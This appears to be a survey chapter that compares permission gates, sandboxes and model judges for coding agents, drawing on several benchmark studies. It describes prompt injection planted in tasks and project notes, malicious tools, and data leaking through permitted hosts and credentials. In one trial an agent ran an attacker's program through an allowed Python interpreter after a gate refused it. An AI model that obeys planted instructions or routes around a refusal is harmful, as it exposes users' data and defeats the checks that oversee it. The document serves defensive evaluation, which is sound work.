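Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with real software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They delivered each goal in four ways, for a total of 340 attacks: text injected into the task, a malicious tool, a script already on the computer, and project code that runs during tests or when the agent imports the project. The agent was mini-SWE-agent, which works through ordinary shell commands.

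| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for tool calls | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| Llama Guard: a model judging each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| AgentSentinel: a model judging events afterwards | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed profile alone | 0% | 8.24% |

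AgentBouncer stopped all but 36 attacks without reducing the number of tasks solved. With only 85 tasks, the difference from the unprotected agent is too small to count as an improvement. Llama Guard stopped about as many attacks by refusing most tool calls, so the agent could hardly work.

The fixed rules blocked legitimate work and also missed attacks, as the results from Chen and Lin and from Li would suggest. AgentSpec refused any call to Python, which stopped many attacks but also kept the agent from testing its code. It missed 89.41% of the attacks through a malicious tool because the harmful action never appeared in the tool call.

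AgentSentinel also watched what programs did, but it ended the process only after an event had occurred. By then, the damage was complete in 24 attacks and partly done in another 37. A single system call can delete a file, so a defence that has to prevent the deletion must act before the call goes through.

When AgentBouncer used its fixed profile without consulting a model, it blocked everything the profile didn't list and stopped every attack. It also blocked the agent from writing to the project, and the agent solved only a few tasks, all by submitting its changes as text without saving them to the source code. The profile was meant to save time, not to be a complete sandbox, so these results don't show how well a sandbox with a writable project would work.

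### What it costs

AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task. The agent took about a minute without it, so the time per task rose by 79%, though a user who leaves an agent to work alone may not mind the delay.

These costs are low only because the model decided fewer than 8 of the 28,167 requests that the average task produced. If it had decided nearly all of them, one task would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours. The fixed profile handled almost 97% of the requests, so the system depends heavily on the choices written into that profile.

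In ordinary work, AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one request in 3.42% of tool calls, but only 0.25% failed as a result. A gate that wrongly refuses a command blocks everything the command would have done, while AgentBouncer blocks only the specific requests it refuses.

### Why some attacks still succeeded

Most of the 36 successful attacks took a step that looked harmless, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Attacks that added code to the shell's startup file succeeded in 5 of 20 cases, because the model's input included which file the program was trying to write to but not what it would write there. The saved decisions let two more attacks succeed. In one, the model had approved access to a whole system folder for a harmless search, which later let the attack read another file in that folder.

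Prompt injection can still influence the model. AgentBouncer withholds tool output from it but, unlike Claude Code's auto mode, includes the agent's explanation. Attacks that placed text in the task succeeded 14.12% of the time, twice as often as the others, though mostly with steps that weren't clearly harmful.

A second language model did slightly better, with 7.65% of attacks succeeding, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. But Joos and Pradel tested only one agent, and all the attacks came from 17 categories adapted from an existing collection. An attacker who knew how AgentBouncer works could also split a harmful action into steps that each look safe.

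### Harm that stays within the limits

Even a sandbox with sound limits doesn't protect what is inside them. An agent that can write to a project can delete a week of unsaved changes or introduce a bug. OpenAI also warns about files that something else will run later, such as build scripts and package managers' automatic scripts. The agent writes such a file inside the sandbox, and a developer or another program runs it outside. Read-only protection covers the best-known files of this kind, but it can't cover the project's source code because the agent needs to edit it.

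Credentials extend an agent's reach beyond the computer. Suppose the environment contains a token that can delete an online database, and the sandbox permits connections to the database's host. The kernel and the proxy let the deletion request through because it uses a permitted connection, and the database deletes the data because the token is valid. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states more generally that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment has.

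The safest approach is to keep credentials out of the agent's environment. Codex's cloud version provides secrets during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. Claude Code can instead give commands a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real credential in requests to approved hosts. This prevents a command from copying the credential and sending it to someone else. However, the command can still use the credential to delete something on an approved host, unless the credential lacks the right to do so.

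An agent can also leak data through permitted destinations. Many projects need GitHub, but anyone can open an account there, so an agent that can upload to GitHub can upload to an attacker's account. Anthropic says that any isolation that permits outgoing connections can leak whatever the agent can read. Limits on reading are therefore as important as limits on the network, but both products allow broad read access by default.

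Unless the proxy decrypts traffic, it has to rely on the host name the program supplies and can't check what the program sends. Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic where users need stronger guarantees. OpenAI says Codex's check on where a host name leads reduces, but doesn't remove, the risk that the destination of a host name will change. It advises teams that face this threat to add controls at a lower level of the network.

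A sandboxed command may also be able to send instructions to a program outside the sandbox. Docker, which runs containers, has very broad rights and accepts instructions through a local connection. The sandbox still limits the command, but it doesn't limit Docker. Anthropic warns that a command with access to Docker's connection effectively has access to the whole computer.

Namespaces, Landlock and seccomp are all parts of the kernel that handles the command's system calls, so a fault in that kernel could let a program out of the sandbox. Joos and Pradel assume that the kernel is trustworthy, so their results don't cover this risk. A container has the same weakness because it shares its host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who breaks it still has to get through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. But a virtual machine doesn't protect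 the online database, because a command inside it can still use a valid token.

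## Security and lost work, measured side by side

Name-based rules, argument-aware rules and sandboxes can all allow harm or hinder work, but on different commands. The table below compares them on five things coding agents do routinely. The name-based rule allows `find`, the text editor `sed` and the test runner `pytest`, and requires user approval for `curl`. The argument-aware rule allows calls that only read and requires user approval for everything else. The sandbox lets commands write to the project folder and connect to approved hosts, and never requires user approval.

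| Command | Name-based rule | Argument-aware rule | Sandbox | What only an approver can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List build files with `find` | Allows it | Allows it | Runs it | Very little |
| Delete build files with `find` | Allows it: false allow if the agent picks the wrong folder | Asks: needless stop if the user wanted a clean-up | Runs it: protects only files outside the project | Whether anyone still needs the files |
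| Edit a project file in place with `sed` | Allows it: false allow if the edit is wrong | Asks: needless stop in most coding tasks | Runs it: a bad edit goes through | Whether the user asked for this change |
| Run the tests with `pytest` | Allows it: false allow if a test does harm | Asks: needless stop in nearly every case | Runs it: a test can still damage the project | Whether to trust the code the tests run |
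| Upload a report with `curl` | Asks: needless stop if the user requested it | Asks: needless stop if the user requested it | Blocks it unless the host is approved, then can't judge what leaves | Whether this recipient may have this report |

Harnesses combine these controls, and one control can change the effect of another. Claude Code has a sandbox mode that approves sandboxed commands automatically. According to Anthropic, commands that change files within the sandbox's limits then run without a prompt, even in manual mode, where the separate file-editing tool would ask. Users who choose this sandbox mode lose most prompts about changes to the project but get a firm limit on where those changes can happen. An ask rule for a particular command restores the prompt for that command.

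An allow rule can also weaken the sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may propose rerunning it outside, and a matching allow rule approves the rerun too. Users can turn these retries off.

### Six harnesses with each control on and off

Zhu and colleagues tested such controls in six working harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They wrote or adapted 23 coding tasks and planted an attack in each, usually as a false step in the project's notes. They ran each task with one control on and with it off, keeping the other settings fixed. Every harness used the same language model, GLM-5.2, and each combination ran ten times, for 2,500 trials in total.

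Each task had two sets of automatic checks. One tested whether the agent had done what the user asked. The other tested whether the attack had taken effect, for example by looking for a changed file or for secret data that had reached the attacker's server. The percentages below are shares of these checks, not of trials, so a task with five attack checks counts five times as much as a task with one.

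| Control | Tasks | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off → on | Work completed, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 2 | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 2 | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Network isolation | 2 | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 2 | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Limits on file paths | 4 | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
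| Permissions for external tools | 3 | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Project trust | 4 | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Prompt injection filter | 2 | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
| Auto-approve | 2 | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |

Allowlists cut attack success by 48.1 percentage points and reduced completed work by 1.5 points. Denylists cut attack success by 40.4 points, and completed work rose by 5.2 points. Network isolation and read-only mode stopped nearly every attack but reduced completed work by 24.5 and 34.0 points, respectively. Auto-approve, which skips confirmations, raised attack success by 66.4 points.

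### Why the figures can't rank the controls

Each control had its own tasks and attacks, so these results don't show that a denylist is better than network isolation. Six of the nine controls had only two tasks each. Attack success without the controls also varied widely. Read-only mode could have reduced attack success by at most 8.3 points, because the attacks in its tasks rarely worked even without it.

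The network isolation attacks would have been hard to stop with any list of command names. In one task, the user asked the agent to repair a project's list of required packages, which meant installing them. The installation automatically sent data to the attacker. To prevent this, a name-based rule would have had to block the package manager, which the agent needed for the task.

The amount of work lost to a control depends on whether the task needs what the control removes. With network isolation on, the agents passed 162 fewer work checks, and 161 of those required the network. They passed 436 of 480 checks on local code, down from 437. In a trial that Zhu and colleagues describe, the harness blocked the connection to the package registry, which prevented both the installation and the leak. A rule that allowed the registry but not the attacker's server might have let the installation succeed.

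The effect of read-only mode also depends on the task. Completed work fell from 82% to 25% when the agent had to write code for a food-ordering service, but only from 54% to 50% when it had to audit bicycle dispatch records. The average drop of 34 points therefore depends on the mix of these two kinds of task.

The effect of turning off auto-approve depends on who reviews the requests instead. In these tests, the reviewer was another language model, not a person. Attack success under that reviewer ranged from 0% to 81.7% across the harnesses, perhaps because they send different actions for approval. In one harness, the reviewer held attack success to 3.3% while the agent completed 94.6% of the work. In another, it stopped every attack, but completed work fell to 50.0%. A human reviewer could stop far fewer attacks, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous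 command.

Averages also hide differences between products. The 20-point loss of work under project trust came from one harness that did not start in any folder marked as untrusted. In the other four, the agents completed all the work, and the attack success rate fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

Limits on file paths stopped every attack in two harnesses and almost none in two others, so the average of 46.9% describes none of them. One of the two successful harnesses was Codex, which uses the operating-system sandbox as its path limit. With the sandbox on, the number of successful attack checks fell from 40 of 40 to zero, while the number of work checks passed rose slightly, from 296 to 301 of 360. The attacks tried to change files outside the permitted folders, which is the kind of harm such a sandbox can prevent, but the result is still useful evidence that an agent can work normally in a sandbox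 that lets it write to the project.

### How incomplete lists got good results

Chen and Lin found that most denylists have gaps, yet denylists stopped nearly every attack in this benchmark. The two findings are compatible because most of the attacks didn't involve searching for gaps.

In both allowlist tasks, the project's notes included an instruction to run a validation program that the attacker had supplied and that wasn't on the allowlist. Neither task included planted instructions to misuse a listed utility, for example by using `find` to delete files, so neither tested an allowlist's main weakness.

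Even so, half the attack checks (180 of 360) succeeded with the allowlist on. The number of successful checks fell from 177 to 51 of 180 in one task, but only from 176 to 129 of 180 in the other. The attack success rate also varied by harness, from 18% to 95%.

In one trial, the gate refused the attacker's program. The agent finished the tests that the user wanted, then ran the program through a Python interpreter that the list allowed. The agent's work passed every check, and every check for the attack showed that it had succeeded. The agent got around the gate because the notes falsely presented the program as required, and the refusal didn't correct that. In another trial, the agent completed the same task without running the program, so the program wasn't necessary. The evidence for this route comes from a single trial, so it may not explain all 180 successes.

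The denylist result depends on one attack. In one of the two tasks, the notes contained an instruction to delete a database table, but this attack never succeeded, even with the denylist off. In the other task, the instruction was to copy a signing key, which developers use to prove that software comes from them. That attack succeeded in 100 of 120 checks with the denylist off and in 3 of 120 with it on.

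A denylist can stop a planted step like this one if it covers the command the agent tries first. The gaps Chen and Lin found matter only if the agent tries another command, and the agent rarely succeeded that way in these trials. An attacker who had tested the instructions against the list could have chosen a method it didn't cover.

Two more harnesses have denylists that users can't turn off, so Zhu and colleagues couldn't compare results with the denylist on and off. In one of these, 24 of the 30 attack checks in the key-copying task succeeded, the same number as in three of the other harnesses with no denylist, presumably because the denylist didn't cover the relevant step.

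The 5.2-point gain in completed work is also a result of the attack. The agents passed 29 more work checks with the denylist than without it, and 15 of those came from reports that the attack had spoiled with material from the signing key when there was no denylist. There is no reason to expect a similar gain when nobody is attacking the agent.

### False allows against needless stops

Li gave several gates the same commands and measured both kinds of error, which makes the comparison fairer. The policy permitted the 161 read-only commands in the set but not the other 316. Seven product gates used this policy as closely as their settings could express it. ShellPlan, Li's own gate, checks arguments against permitted forms and runs the checked command itself.

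| Gate | Read-only commands stopped | Other commands wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Four permissive product gates | 1.9% to 3.7% | 12 to 53 of 316 |
| One intermediate product gate | 11.2% | 18 of 316 |
| Two strict product gates | 17.4% and 23.0% | 2 of 316 each |
| ShellPlan | 7.5% | 0 of 316 |

Among the product gates, fewer needless stops usually meant more false allows. But better rules can reduce one error without increasing the other. The intermediate gate made more errors of both kinds than the best permissive gate, which stopped 2.5% of the read-only commands and wrongly allowed 12 other commands. ShellPlan made fewer errors of both kinds than either strict gate.

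Whether ShellPlan's extra stops are worthwhile depends on how often an agent proposes something harmful. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands and 10 of them break the policy. At the rates Li measured, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Gate | Needless stops | Expected false allows |
|---|---|---|
| Best permissive gate | 248 | 0.4 |
| ShellPlan | 745 | 0 |

ShellPlan would cause almost 500 more needless stops and prevent 0.4 false allows on average. This would be worthwhile only if one false allow did at least as much harm as about 1,300 needless stops, which would take about 3.6 hours of the user's time at ten seconds each. Losing a week's work would easily exceed that, but losing a few build files wouldn't.

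Like the formula for name lists, this calculation is more reliable for mistakes than for attacks. The permissive gate could miss far more than 4% of attacks.

Records of real agents suggest that a gate can be unreliable against attackers yet make few serious errors on commands from ordinary work. Li ran the gates on commands that agents had used while fixing bugs. Three product gates each allowed about 350 commands. Apart from routine updates to Git's index, only four of those broke the read-only policy, all of them in-place edits with `sed`. A deny entry for such edits would have stopped them. Yet one of these three gates had allowed 46% of Li's attack templates.

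Another gate allowed no prohibited commands in the same records, again not counting updates to Git's index. It did this partly by blocking 384 of the 564 read-only steps.

Li's trial with ten models measured these errors in finished tasks. Without a gate, 62 attacks succeeded and the agents completed 93 harmless runs.

| Protection added | Attacks prevented, of 62 | Harmless runs lost, of 93 | Median checking time per task |
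|---|---|---|---|
| Gate from an existing product | 6 | 9 | 2 milliseconds |
| Model judging each command | 56 | 6 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 62 | 19 | 1 millisecond |

The product gate prevented far fewer attacks than the model judge. It also lost more harmless runs, 9 compared with 6, but that difference is too small to mean much. ShellPlan prevented the most attacks and lost the most work. All three would probably lose fewer runs if a person were available to approve stopped commands.

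### What hardened environments cost

Many companies already limit what any program on their computers can do, whether a person or an agent starts it. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how such limits affect agents when there is no attack. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a public collection of difficult jobs for agents that work in a terminal. Each combination tried every task three times at each of three levels:

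- **Open:** the agent has administrator rights, full network access and a writable file system.
- **Ordinary user:** the agent loses its administrator rights, but nothing else changes.
- **Locked down:** the agent is an ordinary user, can connect only to approved domains, and can write only to a few working folders.

Linux enforced the limits on every process. The researchers didn't tell the agents about them, so an agent learned of a limit only when a command failed.

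At the strictest level, every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5 had the largest cost increase, 167.3%, but the smallest drop in success rate of any model, 7.1 points. A team that cares mainly about finished work and a team with a tight budget could therefore reasonably choose different models for the same locked-down environment.

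Some of the lost success was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks required something the strictest level forbids. On the other 82, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points. Some automatic graders were also too narrow. In one task, every run failed because the grader checked for a tool in a folder the agent could no longer write to. When the researchers corrected the grader to accept other locations, 80.6% of the runs passed.

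| Result on the 82 possible tasks | Open | Ordinary user | Locked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights caused 5.6 of the 7.4 points of average loss. Adding the network limits, the file limits and a stricter lock on privileges caused the other 1.8. A developer whose agent already runs under an ordinary account would therefore lose only part of the 7.4 points by adding a sandbox. These figures are averages across these tasks, and a project that depends on a blocked website could lose much more.

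When a command failed, the agents usually kept looking for another way, which explains much of the extra cost. Davidovich and colleagues ran two of the tasks 100 times each at the open and locked-down levels, with a single model. The median cost roughly tripled in both tasks under lockdown. The success rate stayed at 84% in one task and fell from 90% to 29% in the other. Nearly all the added cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source when the usual way of getting it failed.

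This persistence is useful when the limit is incidental to the task, but it also led an agent in the allowlist test to run an attacker's program by another route. *Permission Denied* measures only the work lost to the restrictions, so it can't show how well they block such attempts.

A team can predict much of the lost work and added expense before it uses an agent. Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution, and the researchers ran these solutions under the strictest limits. For 50 tasks, the solution still worked, and the agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. For 32 others, the solution failed, although another one was possible, and the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The average cost of a task rose by 14% in the first group and by 159% in the second. A company's closest equivalent for its own project is to run the usual installation, build and tests inside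 the sandbox first. If they fail, the team can add the missing tool or approve the required host before the agent spends time and money on a workaround.
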